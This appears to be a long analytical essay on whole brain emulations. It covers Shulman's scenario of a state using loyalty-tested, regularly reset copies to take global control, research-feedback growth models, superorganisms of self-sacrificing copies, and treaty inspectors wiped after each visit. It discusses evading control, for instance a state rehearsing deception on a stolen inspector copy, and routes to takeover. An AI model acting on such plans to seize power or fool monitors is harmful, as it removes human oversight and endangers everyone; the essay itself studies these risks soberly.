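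### From loyal volunteers to control abroad

In Shulman's national scenario, a leading country with a large share of the world's computers on its territory builds its first em through its own Manhattan Project. The government chooses to scan intelligent people who know the relevant science and share the project's aims. Shulman thinks the original Manhattan Project was better at keeping secrets from Nazi Germany than from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism.

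The project then tests the ems more harshly than any employer could test a person. It can put one copy under pressure until that copy breaks, examine the simulated brain directly, and begin again with a fresh copy. Once the ems start work, the project regularly replaces them with saved versions, so their loyalties have little time to change. It also checks how any improvement affects their motives before keeping it.

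Next, the government turns its server farms over to the ems that pass. Many take control of military robots and automated vehicles, while others watch the human population. Shulman considers the state completely safe from rebellion at this stage. A foreign attack would mean nuclear war, as it would today.

Meanwhile, other ems do research. One em can study a subject at a thousand or a million times human speed, then split into many copies that apply what it has learned. Shulman expects this workforce to do billions of person-years of work, build new infrastructure after some days, and extend the state's control to the rest of the planet. The result would be a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top.

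That timetable requires an enormous amount of computing. A million ems running at a million times human speed would do about 2.7 billion person-years of work a day. If the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, as in Hanson's analysis, they would need as much hardware as a trillion ems at human speed. Early ems would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips each, so a state that seized ten million chips could run only 250 to 1,000 of them. Shulman has a later stage in mind, when ems already cost less than well-paid humans and a government could run millions of them at once. To get from millions to the equivalent of a trillion quickly, the ems would have to make their own software far more efficient.

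Hanson also doubted that copies would stay loyal to each other, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Shulman answered that frequent resets would keep them loyal, an argument that is part of his case for superorganisms. Shulman was not recommending the scenario, and would prefer treaties backed by inspection to trusting the leading developer's motives.

### When ems do their own research

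A project that can run an em engineer for less than a human engineer's salary no longer has to wait for universities to train people. It can turn computers into researchers. Shulman describes what happens next with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and ems have spent improving the design of emulations. The hardware, h, is the number of standard units of computing the project has. The efficiency, e, is the number of em researchers that one unit can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

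ds/dt = h · e(s)

For example, 1,000 machines that each run two researchers add 2,000 researcher-years to the stock every year. Their findings improve the software, so the same machines can run more researchers the year after. Shulman treats h as fixed in the short run.

The outcome then depends on how much efficiency improves as knowledge grows. Shulman doesn't specify e(s), but three simple versions show some possibilities. In each, c is a constant, knowledge starts at s = 1, and hc is 0.7 a year.

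Suppose efficiency (e) rises in proportion to knowledge (s), so e = c · s. With hardware h, knowledge then grows at the rate ds/dt = hc · s, which gives s = exp(hc · t). Knowledge doubles every 0.693/hc years, or about once a year. With ten times the hardware, it doubles about every 36 days.

If efficiency rises only with the square root of knowledge, e = c · √s, the solution is s = (1 + hc · t/2)². Knowledge then grows quadratically, and each doubling takes about 41 percent longer than the one before.

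If efficiency rises with the square of knowledge, e = c · s², the solution is s = 1/(1 − hc · t). Each doubling of knowledge takes half as long as the last, and s becomes infinite after 1/(hc) years, or about 17 months.

| Efficiency | First three doublings of knowledge | Time to 1,000 times the starting knowledge | The same with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = c · √s | 1.2, 1.7 and 2.4 years | 87 years | 8.7 years |
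| e = c · s | 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0 years | 9.9 years | 1 year |
| e = c · s² | 8.6, 4.3 and 2.1 months | 17 months | 52 days |

Shulman claimed that steady doubling would require a very specific function e(s), and a different one for each amount of hardware, h. He was right about the first part, because among these curves only e = c · s produces steady doubling, but it does so with any amount of hardware. The function has to change with h only if the doubling time must stay the same. To keep knowledge doubling once a year with ten times the hardware, c would have to be a tenth as large.

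He also wrote that ten times the hardware needed for steady doubling would bring "an immediate explosion" of improvement. The equation doesn't support this if "explosion" means accelerating growth. Since h multiplies the whole right-hand side, ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner but leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. A state that seized more server farms could progress much faster, but it couldn't turn diminishing returns into accelerating growth. Even so, doubling every 36 days would look like an explosion to a rival whose knowledge doubles once a year.

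### How strong the feedback might be

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) solves the same kind of equation for AI systems that improve themselves and finds the same boundary. Growth is exponential when the power is exactly 1. When the power is above 1, growth reaches a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve becomes infinite. Ord expects some limit to intervene before anything real becomes infinite, but the curve may still describe a large part of the rise.

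Economists call this power the returns to research, r, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Nobody can measure it for emulations because none exist, so the nearest evidence comes from AI software. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but the 90 percent ranges for two of them extend well below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the returns to efficiency at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates without further growth in computing or staff in 49 percent of the paper's simulations.

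Across that range, progress could either slow or accelerate. If r is 0.45, each doubling of knowledge takes about 46 percent longer than the last. At 1.07 it takes about 5 percent less time, and at 2.52 about a third as long. Shulman later gave a more optimistic figure for computer hardware on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that computing power had historically doubled four to five times for each doubling of labour. If emulation software improved as easily, a national project would be well within the explosive range, but a figure for chips may not apply to software. Chan and colleagues also note that a standard study of such returns measures research spending, which includes equipment, and that the return to labour alone would be lower.

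In Tadepalli's model, AI progress accelerates only if AI also takes over research tasks fast enough, because the tasks left to humans hold back everything else. Ems have an advantage over AI here, because an em could do any desk research its original could from its first day at work. Laboratory experiments would still take time, and some of the hardware would have to be used for testing new versions instead of running researchers.

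But emulation software probably has a lower ceiling, if most of the savings come from cutting unneeded detail, as Hanson expects. Once engineers have removed all of that detail, e stops rising and knowledge grows at a constant rate, whatever r was before. A rival that reaches the same ceiling a year later has equally good software, so the leader has to use its advantage before then. Shulman would answer that the ems could switch from emulation to designing AI from scratch, or to building automated factories that might double in number in less than a week.

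Ord describes another limit, which he calls the generation time, the time the feedback loop takes to get from one improved version to the next. He shows that growth can't reach a vertical asymptote unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. For ems, each round includes checking that the new version is still sane and loyal, and some problems may appear only after months of experience. A test that lasts a year of the em's own time takes 73 days at a fivefold speed-up. More hardware lets the project run more tests side by side, but each still takes 73 days. The project can complete only five rounds a year, so even if every round doubles efficiency, the gain is 32-fold in the first year.

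In Shulman's scenario, the state must test the ems very carefully because it gives them its weapons, but improvement must also be very fast. A government can have both careful tests and fast improvement only if the ems already run very fast or a short test can reveal disloyalty. Otherwise, a careful government risks losing to one that skips the tests, as Miller feared.

### Would the leader's research really cost less?

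Hanson thought Shulman's argument rested on a basic economic mistake. A firm that sells ems for more than they cost makes a profit, but that profit buys no more research than money from any other source. Yudkowsky replied that the firm with the cheapest ems would get the cheapest research. Hanson answered that the real cost of using a product yourself is the money you could have made by selling it or renting it out.

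Suppose an em engineer runs on hardware that rents for $20,000 a year, while human engineers earn $100,000. If the leading firm uses the em for its own research, it gives up the $100,000 a customer would have paid, so its research costs as much as a rival's. Hanson added that if firms gained much by supplying themselves, they would merge into large groups and buy everything from each other. But such conglomerates tend to be inefficient.

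This argument works if hardware is scarce, because every machine the firm uses for research is one it can't rent out. It fails if hardware is plentiful and the firm has the only good template. In the earlier example, the owner of the only template made the most profit by charging $40,000 and turning away customers who would only pay less. That owner can run one more em for its own research without losing a customer, so the em costs it only $20,000. A rival has to pay $40,000 to rent the same em, or $100,000 for a human if the owner refuses to rent ems to anyone. The owner therefore gets two to five times as much research per dollar. That is a real advantage, but much smaller than the "vastly, vastly" higher return that Shulman claimed. The owner may also gain time, because it can copy trained engineers faster than a rival can hire them.

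Shulman also argued that selling would put the secret at risk. Suppose the design is worth $1 trillion as long as nobody else has it, and renting out a million ems brings in $80 billion a year after hardware costs. If renting adds a 10 percent chance each year that someone steals the design, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, so the firm does better to keep its ems in-house and improve them. If the added risk is only 5 percent, the expected loss falls to $50 billion a year, and the firm should rent them out. The choice therefore depends more on how easily a customer could steal the design than on the general principle of opportunity cost. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies sell a service and keep their code private, and an em firm might do the same.

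Miller made a different objection, that early revenue might give the leading firm no financial advantage. Suppose firm A has an affordable em and firm B has only an expensive one. A can earn more from each dollar, but B can borrow all the money it needs if investors expect it to be profitable in the long run. This is convincing when the firms are close. But investors lend to B because they expect it to catch up, and they won't lend if they think A is about to take a permanent lead.

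Shulman replied that such loans require secure property and a way to approach lenders without alerting the government, and that an em firm might have neither. If officials learned what the firm had, they could seize it. And if its research succeeded completely, no court could make it repay its debts, so lenders would have to trust it to repay them voluntarily.

He therefore considered how a firm might grow in secret. Its ems could write books, music and computer games, and the firm could sell them online through an existing company without revealing who made them. It could also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives anonymously and bargain for time on their servers. To prove that it had ems, it might have one running at a thousand times human speed produce a long, original text immediately on request. None of this seems likely with early ems, which would be too slow and expensive.

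Unlike a firm, a government doesn't need customers or lenders, and it can order server farms at home to run its ems. The businesses that used those servers would lose a great deal, so Hanson is right that the research would not be free. But a government that expects a decisive victory may accept that loss, as governments do in wartime. Hanson also complained that Shulman's groups save and reinvest like people who expect a war. This is a strong objection if the group is a firm, because shareholders eventually want to be paid, but a defence ministry is supposed to prepare for war.

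### How much of a lead would be enough

Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion in AI to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. The feedback model shows when an em project could do the same. Suppose two states have equal hardware, with hc at 7 a year, and the same starting knowledge, but one starts three months earlier.

A three-month lead could be temporary or decisive, depending on how e varies with s. With e = c · √s, the leader's software is 1.9 times as efficient as the follower's when the follower starts, but only 1.2 times as efficient a year later. With e = c · s, it stays 5.8 times as efficient for as long as the model holds. With e = c · s², the efficiency of the leader's software becomes infinite after 52 days, so in practice it would reach some physical limit before the follower starts.

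How much hardware each state has also matters. If both start on the same day but one has ten times as much hardware, its software is about 540 times as efficient as the other's after a year when e = c · s, but only about 3.3 times as efficient when e = c · √s. Shulman's scenario is therefore more plausible for a country that already has most of the world's computers than for one that only gets its first em working a few months early.

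Better software would not by itself give a state control over other countries. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if its military power rose very suddenly and if it could prevent nuclear retaliation. An em project would have to meet the same conditions. Shulman assumes that nuclear weapons protect the leading state while its ems do their research. But nuclear weapons also protect any rival that has them, until the ems find a way around that protection. Nobody knows how many researcher-years that would take, or whether it is possible.

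### A society of tested minds

If such a project succeeded, officials would decide who was copied. Lenders in Hanson's market look for people who will work hard and repay their debts, whereas officials would look for people who could pass the state's loyalty tests. Copies of a few such people might do most of the research, run the army and watch everyone else. The state would not need to pay them market wages, and a planning office could decide how many copies of each to run.

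A world in which one state takes a decisive lead could avoid some of the harm that Shulman expects from open competition. He wrote that a state with loyal ems could disarm the world's dictatorships and stop rival groups from using up the resources of space in a race to claim them. He added that social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might run the same kind of project as a dictator would, because they feared what would happen if someone else took the lead first.

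Human citizens would depend on the goodwill of whoever was in charge. Governments now have selfish reasons to treat people tolerably, because they can tax them and trade with them. Shulman pointed out that these reasons disappear when human work is worth less than it costs to keep a human alive. He expected most winners to begin by disarming everyone else and to kill only to stop others from building the same technology. But even a group that started with good intentions might eventually prefer to keep the world's resources for itself.

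The winning state's values also might not be those of its people. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controls a superintelligence could overpower their own country as well as foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. They add that a project built quickly and in secret would leave voters no say in it. Putting loyal ems in control of the army would also make a coup easier. Soldiers today can refuse an illegal order, and a dictator has to worry that they will. A project that deleted every em who might refuse would remove that protection.

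The arrangement could also last a very long time. In Shulman's scenario, earlier versions of the ems check the values of later ones and restore old copies when they find a change. This would prevent the gradual drift that has altered every human government. It would also preserve any flaw in the people originally chosen, because the ems judging each new version would share it.

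## The case that groups of loyal copies would win out

In Shulman's state project, officials keep their ems loyal by testing them and regularly restoring saved versions. Two years after that debate, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he described superorganisms, groups whose members accept deletion for their shared aims. He argued that these groups would probably come to dominate even if no government planned it, because they would outcompete everyone else.

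In the abstract of a 2010 Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman compared superorganisms to social insects and to the cells of a body. A worker bee that dies defending the hive still passes on many of her genes through the queen. Likewise, an em who accepts deletion loses little of what it cares about if a copy with the same aims carries on. Shulman reasons that selection for self-sacrifice is stronger when cooperation brings larger benefits, and he thinks the benefits would be extremely large for ems.

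Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He agrees that cooperation can bring huge gains, especially in war, but he doubts that ems would need shared values to get most of them.

### Workers who restart at their best

People work less well when they are tired, distracted or bored, and not at all when they are asleep. An operator who saves an em at regular intervals can find the moment when it worked best and load that version for every short task, as the hospital in Alexander's example did with its surgeon. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For example, an em might sleep for 8 hours a day, work for 10 at an average of 70 percent of its peak, and spend 6 on everything else. It would do the equivalent of 7 peak hours of work a day, while a succession of fresh copies on the same hardware could do up to 24.

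For a longer job, the em first learns what it needs to know, and the operator then saves it again. An em lawyer might spend a week reading the documents in a case. Fifty copies, with that reading fresh in mind, could then each draft one part of the argument before the firm deleted them.

Members of a superorganism would agree to this, whereas Shulman expects self-concerned ems to try to escape. Hanson thinks a contract would be enough. An em can accept the terms before anyone copies it, so the copy begins life remembering that it agreed to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay to live. He points out that under ordinary property rights, farmers long faced starvation if their land didn't feed them. Competition would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but accepting them requires much less than devotion to a group.

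For routine work, Hanson is probably right. A copy that exists for an hour can do its job without sharing its employer's aims. Most of the ems in *The Age of Em* are short-lived copies working under contract. The practice of restarting workers at their peak is therefore a reason to expect many short-lived copies, but little reason to expect superorganisms. However, contracts need someone to enforce them, which is a problem where no court has power.

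### Training by trial and error

Restarting raises output only once. Shulman thought that better training would matter more, because its gains accumulate. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies of one em in different ways, test them, use the best one as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most of these alterations would leave an em impaired or mentally ill, but the group could keep the few that helped.

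Shulman gives no estimate of the gains, but a simple model shows how they depend on the number of copies. Suppose the results of different teaching methods follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percent of output. On average, the best of 1,000 copies will be about 6.5 percent above the mean, and the best of a million about 9.7 percent. If each round's gain carries over to the next and results keep varying as much, ten rounds will raise output by 87 percent with 1,000 copies per round, and by about 150 percent with a million. Real gains would be smaller, because some of the top scores would be due to luck.

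Training a million copies costs a thousand times as much as training 1,000 and yields less than twice the gain. If each copy trains for three months on hardware that rents for $20,000 a year, a round costs $5 million with 1,000 copies and $5 billion with a million. A medium-sized firm that could find 1,000 willing copies would get much of the benefit.

The advantage also depends on whether the methods work for other ems. Shulman expects some to suit only the person they were developed on, which would help that person's copies pull ahead. Others would work on unrelated ems, so rivals could buy or steal them.

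Hanson objects that a group which allows only brief copies of one central em would innovate far less. If 1,000 copies of an accountant work for different clients for a year, the group can make one of them its next template, but there may be no easy way to merge their minds. Without merging, the group keeps one year of experience out of a thousand, plus whatever the other copies wrote down. A template that is best at the average task may also be much worse at each task than a specialist.

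Shulman's method of saving ems after they have learned something would let the group keep a separate template for each speciality. But those templates would have lived different lives, and they might stop wanting the same things. Resetting the copies more often would keep them alike but erase more of what they have learned.

Hanson accepts part of Shulman's case. In a note added to his post, he says that an em labour market would have a natural efficient scale of training, with all the workers in some range of tasks copied from one intensely trained em. Those workers would find it easier to share values and would coordinate a bit better. He sees no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

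### Secrets without courts

Somebody has to pay for the experiments, and self-interested copies could wipe out the investor's profit by duplicating themselves. The owner of the only lawyer template in the earlier example made $125 million a year by renting out 6,250 copies at $40,000 each, twice the cost of their hardware. If those copies were free to duplicate themselves, each could make almost $20,000 a year from a duplicate. But if they all did, the number of lawyers would double to 12,500, pay would fall to about $28,300, and total profit would fall to $104 million. If they all did it again, pay would fall to $20,000, the cost of the hardware, and there would be no profit.

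Patents and copyright might prevent this, but Shulman expects a lot of piracy, because em labour would be a much larger share of business costs than any software is today. A superorganism would need the courts less, because its members would limit their own numbers and leave the profit to the group, which could spend it on more experiments.

Hanson answers that the group would still need property rights, because copies of other ems might rob or enslave its members. Once a legal system exists to prevent that, applying it within a family of copies would take little extra effort. Legal enforcement works well for debts and contracts but less well for secrets. A court can punish a thief, but it can't make a stolen template secret again, and the thief may be in another country. Loyal copies would therefore have some advantage in guarding a template, though a firm could get part of the same protection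 by keeping all its ems on its own machines.

### The cost of keeping values the same

The groups Shulman describes would keep their values fixed with the same tests and resets as the state project in his scenario. He argues that any number of copies could then work together, even without laws to bind them.

Hanson sees evidence against this in nature and in human organisations. The parts of a single brain share values more than the members of a family or species do, and the members of a team share them more than the members of a nation do. Nobody knows whether values can be separated from the rest of a mind, though Hanson thinks Shulman pictures them as a small file that takes almost no effort to install throughout a large system. Parts of such a system that adapt to different conditions may develop different values, and finding and correcting those differences could take a lot of resources.

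The computer engineer Wei Dai gives a reason to think past organisations are a poor guide. Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) is about artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any mental work people can, but part of the argument also applies to ems. Coordination costs grow faster than the number of people involved, so companies stop growing at a certain size. Dai blames many of those costs on differences in values, which force managers to monitor employees and lead people to conceal what they know. A company whose workers all wanted what its chief executive wanted would avoid these costs and could grow much larger. Looking only at efficiency, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control the whole economy.

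For ems, this holds only as long as the copies keep the same aims, which again requires frequent resets. Even copies with the same aims need information to coordinate. A thousand copies who all want to rescue people from a flood still have to find out who has the boats and which streets the others have searched. Hanson notes more generally that a group can agree perfectly about values and still coordinate poorly.

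Hanson later found more support in the history of families. In most farming societies, according to *Beware Extended Family*, clans organised production, marriage, politics, war and law, and people trusted their own clan but not outsiders. Hanson credits much of the wealth of industrial societies to the weakening of clans, because industry needs people to change jobs and deal fairly with strangers. He expects em firms to be similarly wary of favouritism among copies. The comparison is imperfect, since a family business has to choose among the relatives it has, while a clan of copies can train a fresh member for any post. But a firm staffed by one clan would still do badly at whatever the clan's template did badly.

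Another of Hanson's objections is less convincing. He argues that evolution has long selected for human minds that fit into loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. But the members of most human teams were not genetically identical, so there was little selection pressure to make them as loyal as the cells of a body.

### When a small advantage decides who survives

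Shulman's argument depends on competition so intense that modest differences in productivity matter. Once wages have fallen to subsistence, workers earn only enough to keep running. Suppose all ems earn $20,000 and spend all of it renting the hardware they run on, and a new group appears whose members do 5 percent more work. Firms will pay up to $21,000 for the hardware to run them. If the group is large enough to bid rents up that far, the other ems can no longer afford to run unless they have savings or own their machines. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily become the majority in an unregulated market.

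The speed of the change depends on who pays for the new copies. A group that began with one-thousandth of all ems and grew only by reinvesting its 5 percent margin each year would take about 140 years to make up half of them. But hardware owners can earn up to $1,000 more per machine by running the better workers, so they have a reason to switch as soon as copies are available.

The same competitive pressure will also drive out a group that gains 5 percent from loyalty but loses 6 percent because its members forget what they learn. Low wages select for whatever is most productive, so Shulman still has to show that loyal groups would be more productive than ordinary ems working under contract. The best person to copy may also differ by trade. Someone whose copies make slightly better lawyers than anyone else's may make mediocre engineers, and because copying is cheap, each trade can choose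 whom to copy.

### Competition between countries

A government could ban companies from deleting ems at will, or limit how many copies they make. Shulman argues that its economy would then grow more slowly than that of a country that allowed superorganisms. The government might drop its rules to avoid falling behind. If it kept them, the other country would gain most of the world's economic power and might eventually be strong enough to disarm it. Shulman adds that the ban might be hard to enforce without em police officers, who might have to form a superorganism to keep their values stable.

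How soon this would happen depends on how fast economies are growing and how much their growth rates differ. The table shows how long the permissive country would take to become ten times as large as a rival that started at the same size.

| Growth rate of the country with the ban | If the permissive economy doubles every month | If it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent lower | 2.8 years | 50 years |
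| Half as high | 6.6 months | 10 years |

These times assume that the difference in growth rates lasts. A one-off gain, such as restarting workers at their peak, would not produce a lasting difference. In Hanson's growth model, the long-run growth rate depends on how fast technology improves and how fast computers get cheaper. The amount of work each em does affects the size of the economy but not this rate. With his figures, a country whose ems each did three times as much work would end up with about 3.3 times the output of an otherwise equal rival, and both would then grow equally fast. If economies doubled every 18 months, the rival would remain about two and a half years behind.

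A country with a third of its neighbour's output would be at a serious disadvantage, but it would still be hard to disarm if it had a nuclear arsenal. Superorganisms might be more willing to accept enormous casualties, however, because they could replace the dead. The gap in output would keep widening only if the permissive country kept finding improvements that others couldn't use. If a training method works on unrelated ems, a country could forbid the experiments at home and buy the results, much as countries now use drugs tested abroad.

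A government could also ban only groups that demand complete loyalty, and still allow short-lived copies who agreed to their terms in advance. If Hanson is right about contracts, this narrower ban would reduce output only a little. The pressure to allow full superorganisms is strong only if they are much more productive than copies under contract.

### What unchecked competition might select away

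Shulman thinks that competition within and between countries would favour superorganisms unless a singleton controlled that competition. He thinks Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) gives a reason to want such control, because it questions the common belief that evolution tends towards richer and more valuable forms of life.

Bostrom describes two ways competition among advanced minds could destroy what people value. In the first, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their mental functions to standard specialised programs, until only efficient combinations of these programs remain, which may have no conscious experience. In the second, minds stay conscious but lose humour, love, play and art, because time spent on them no longer gives them a competitive advantage. Bostrom suggests that such activities helped our ancestors partly because they were hard-to-fake signals of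 health and skill. An employer who could inspect an em's abilities directly would not need these signals.

Shulman explains how competition might push ems in this direction. Suppose an alteration makes an em more productive but risks insanity or changed values. If groups that fall behind can't pay for hardware, a group may have to accept the risk because its rivals will. After many such changes, the survivors might retain nothing that earlier humans or ems would have valued.

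Bostrom argued that this could happen but did not show that it was likely. Early ems would have some protection, because engineers who don't understand how a brain works can't easily remove its sense of humour and keep the rest. That protection would weaken as they learned more. Saved copies would also help, since a group could compare its members with an old version and undo changes it disliked. But a group that gave up productivity to do so would be at a disadvantage against its competitors.

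Shulman thinks superorganisms would make it easier for a singleton to form. This would raise the risk that a singleton with terrible values takes over, but reduce the risk that competition continues until nothing valuable is left.

### Inspectors who forget what they saw

Two hostile states may both want to ban a dangerous technology and still fail to agree, because neither can check that the other is complying. An inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may also learn things that would help in an attack. Shulman proposes a solution for two states, each governed by copies from a different superorganism.

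Each state contributes copies to a joint inspection team. The team runs inside a program that protects it from tampering, and both sides can read the program's code. All the inspectors see the same camera and sensor feeds, and each can raise an alarm without the others' consent. They can send only short, public messages, which makes it hard to hide coded information in them. Operators regularly restore the team to an earlier saved version, so the inspectors forget the places they visited. The inspected state therefore reveals very little beyond whether it is complying.

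Shulman imagines a government with one loyal copy watching each of the other residents. If those copies ran at the same speed as the ems they watched, they would take up half the hardware. Random checks would need far less. If inspectors looked at a random 1 percent of all working hours, a forbidden project that needed 1,000 hours would escape detection about once in 23,000 attempts, provided the inspectors recognised it when they saw it.

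The scheme has weak points. Inspectors can't check a computer they don't know about, and a program with readable code may still run on hardware with a hidden flaw. Regular resets also make the inspectors predictable, so a state that stole the saved copy could rehearse a deception on it thousands of times before the real visit. Using several teams from different templates would make such a deception harder.

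Hanson's objections are much weaker here than in the labour market. An inspector doesn't have to be inventive, and keeping a few thousand copies loyal costs little compared with a war or an arms race. Rival states also have no court above them to enforce a contract. The scheme doesn't require whole populations of superorganisms, since a state of ordinary humans or ems could supply a few trustworthy inspectors.

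If more states joined and the inspectors enforced more rules, the treaty could grow into a singleton without conquest. Shulman says such a government could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Two dictators could sign as easily as two democracies, and might use the inspectors to protect each other from rebellion. As in the state project, regular resets would preserve the founders' choices. A liberal version would therefore need rules that let citizens amend the treaty and replace the templates of its enforcers.

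Shulman advises selecting, testing and raising the first ems carefully, so that any singleton they form has more humane values. This helps only if the people who choose the first ems have time to take this care and want more than to win.

### Larger groups or a single group

Hanson and Shulman disagree more about whether a family of copies would act as one than about how large it would be. If a billion ems descended from about 1,000 people, the low end in Hanson's scenario, the average family would have about a million members. In his scenario, each member still has its own interests.

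His view seems more likely in most of the economy. Employers can get short-lived copies through contracts, courts can settle many disputes between relatives, and workers who keep their memories can go on learning. Shulman's argument is stronger for guards, police officers and inspectors, where one traitor can do enormous damage and repeated resets do less harm. Those are also the jobs that give a group political power, so superorganisms could be important even if they did only a small part of the world's work.

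To form a single worldwide group through the market, one family of copies would have to beat the specialists in almost every trade, or gain so much from its size that specialisation hardly mattered. Dai expects some countries to put all their productive resources under one AI and outcompete any that refuse. But if several countries did this at about the same time, none would have an obvious advantage over the others. Hanson concluded that Shulman had shown only that em organisations might be "somewhat larger". That is a fair judgement of the economic argument, but it underrates the treaty argument, because a negotiated singleton can include many groups with different values, as long as they can verify that everyone is keeping the agreement.

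### A society of blocs

If superorganisms came to dominate, the important actors would be large blocs of nearly identical minds. A bloc could own companies, run a ministry or sign a treaty, and outsiders would judge a copy mainly by the bloc it belonged to. Elections with one vote per mind would make little sense, because a bloc with enough hardware could create a million voters overnight. A constitution might have to give votes to blocs instead, or limit how many copies each bloc could make.

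An individual copy would matter very little to the bloc. If it were deleted, the bloc would lose a few hours or weeks of memory, and an identical worker could take its place at once. The bloc would also have a reason to treat any change of mind as a fault. A member who came to believe the shared aims were mistaken would have until the next reset to persuade the others.

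## Which technology arrives last, and how that shapes the outcome

Every account of the transition depends on how many emulations ("ems") can run soon after the first one works. If one em needs a billion dollars' worth of computers, even a rich government can afford only a few hundred. If a million dollars' worth of computers can run a thousand, a small company could have more em workers within a week than it ever had human ones. The number depends heavily on whether computing power, brain scanning or cell models is the last to become good enough.

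In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the danger probably depends on the order of the research leading up to emulation. They think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also think, less confidently, that it may be safer if researchers scan brains before they fully understand them. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of online notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that the order also affects how much warning people get.

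### How hardware can wait for software

The case for "sooner is safer" resembles an earlier argument about AI. Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) examined the claim that cheap computers would bring human-level AI before 2060. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) explained their answer that if computing power is what holds AI back, the first human-level AI will need about the largest machine its developers can afford. That will leave little capacity for more copies, so the number of AIs can grow only as fast as hardware does.

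If software holds AI back, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. Whoever finds them can immediately run many copies of the AI, or a few very fast ones. Sandberg calls this spare capacity a "hardware overhang". He finds it hard to make a coherent case for a transition that is both late and smooth. He adds that emulation could have an overhang too if the neuroscience stalls.

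Suppose computer prices halve every two years, and $1 million first buys enough hardware to run one em D years before anybody knows how to build one. When somebody learns how, $1 million will buy enough hardware to run 2^(D/2) ems. That is 32 ems if D is 10, about 1,000 if D is 20 and about a million if D is 40.

The first em would probably waste some of this capacity, since Hanson expects it to reproduce far more detail than it needs. If that made the em a thousand times too expensive, it would offset 20 years of falling computer prices. But engineers might remove the excess detail within months, so the jump would come slightly later and still be large.

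Sandberg also doubts that money can shorten the wait for ideas by much. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't make more progress than a thousand people working for ten, because each experiment has to finish before anyone can plan the next. If neuroscience works this way, a government in a hurry could buy scanners and computers far more easily than it could speed up the research needed to understand brain cells.

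### Computing last: a slow and expensive start

If computing power is the last technology to arrive, researchers will already have good scans and working cell models, and can calculate what a human emulation would cost. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, expects plenty of warning in this case, because emulations of smaller animals would show that the method works while a human brain was still too big to run.

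Sandberg suggests that ems start to compete with human workers once the hardware to run one costs about $1 million. If the first em needs a $1 billion machine, and hardware prices halve every two years, the price will take 20 years to fall that far. Legislators would have two decades in which ems existed but almost nobody could afford one.

Many rivals could take part, because computers get cheaper for all of them. A project with ten times its rivals' budget could still run its first em six or seven years before they did. That lead is much longer than the one year Hanson expects, but it would be worth less, because the leader would have one expensive em instead of a workforce. The computer running it might also be hard to hide, because in most of Sandberg's scenarios an em uses far more power than a biological brain, and in some it uses more electricity than the whole world now produces.

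The society Hanson describes follows most naturally if cheap computing arrives last, because rivals can catch up while ems are still expensive. Human workers would also have years to buy shares or lobby for a tax on ems. At first, though, the ems might not be very varied, even with many scans to choose from, because an owner who can run only three ems will pick the three most productive people.

### Scanning last: a few people copied many times

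If scanning arrives last, computers will already be cheap and the cell models will already work when someone first successfully scans a whole human brain. That scan produces a single template, and its owner can run as many copies as the available hardware allows. Sandberg notes that a few brains might then supply the templates for many emulations, as Hanson also suggested in 1994.

Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, thinks that mapping the wiring of a human brain would approach the price of past scientific megaprojects if each neuron cost ten cents to reconstruct. A brain has 86 billion neurons, so each person would cost $8.6 billion. Hanson thinks a competitive labour market needs a thousand scanned people, which would cost $8.6 trillion. At that price per person, a handful of governments and companies could pay for one or two people each.

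The owner of the first scanning plant would also have an advantage over later owners. In Schons's budget for mapping mouse brains, the infrastructure costs $150 million to $250 million, and each brain adds $30 million to $90 million. If human scanning has a similar cost structure, the first owner could scan a second person for much less than a rival would spend to scan its first. Rivals might instead buy or steal a finished scan, so the advantage would depend heavily on computer security.

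Outsiders would have some warning, because they could count microscopes and follow the price per neuron, but the economic change would still be abrupt once the first scan worked. A few owners could keep the price of em labour well above the cost of hardware, like the owner of the only lawyer template in the earlier example. If a billion ems came from 30 people, each family would have about 33 million members, which would help Shulman's superorganisms form. Having so few originals would also make society fragile, since a trick that fooled one member of a family might fool them all.

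### Cell models last: many emulations at once

Suppose that computers are cheap and laboratories have stored scans of many people, but nobody knows how some synapses change with experience. Once a team works this out, it can turn every adequate scan into an emulation. Sandberg warns that such a breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after society has decided that the field is making no progress and isn't worth watching.

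A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares emulation to picking the lock on an advanced civilisation's store of nanotechnology. Better lockpicks bring no nanotechnology until one opens the door. Similarly, finding the missing rule for learning could turn an emulation of little use to employers into one as useful as a person. Animal emulations would give some warning, but if mouse and human cells follow similar rules, a working mouse emulation might come only shortly before a human one.

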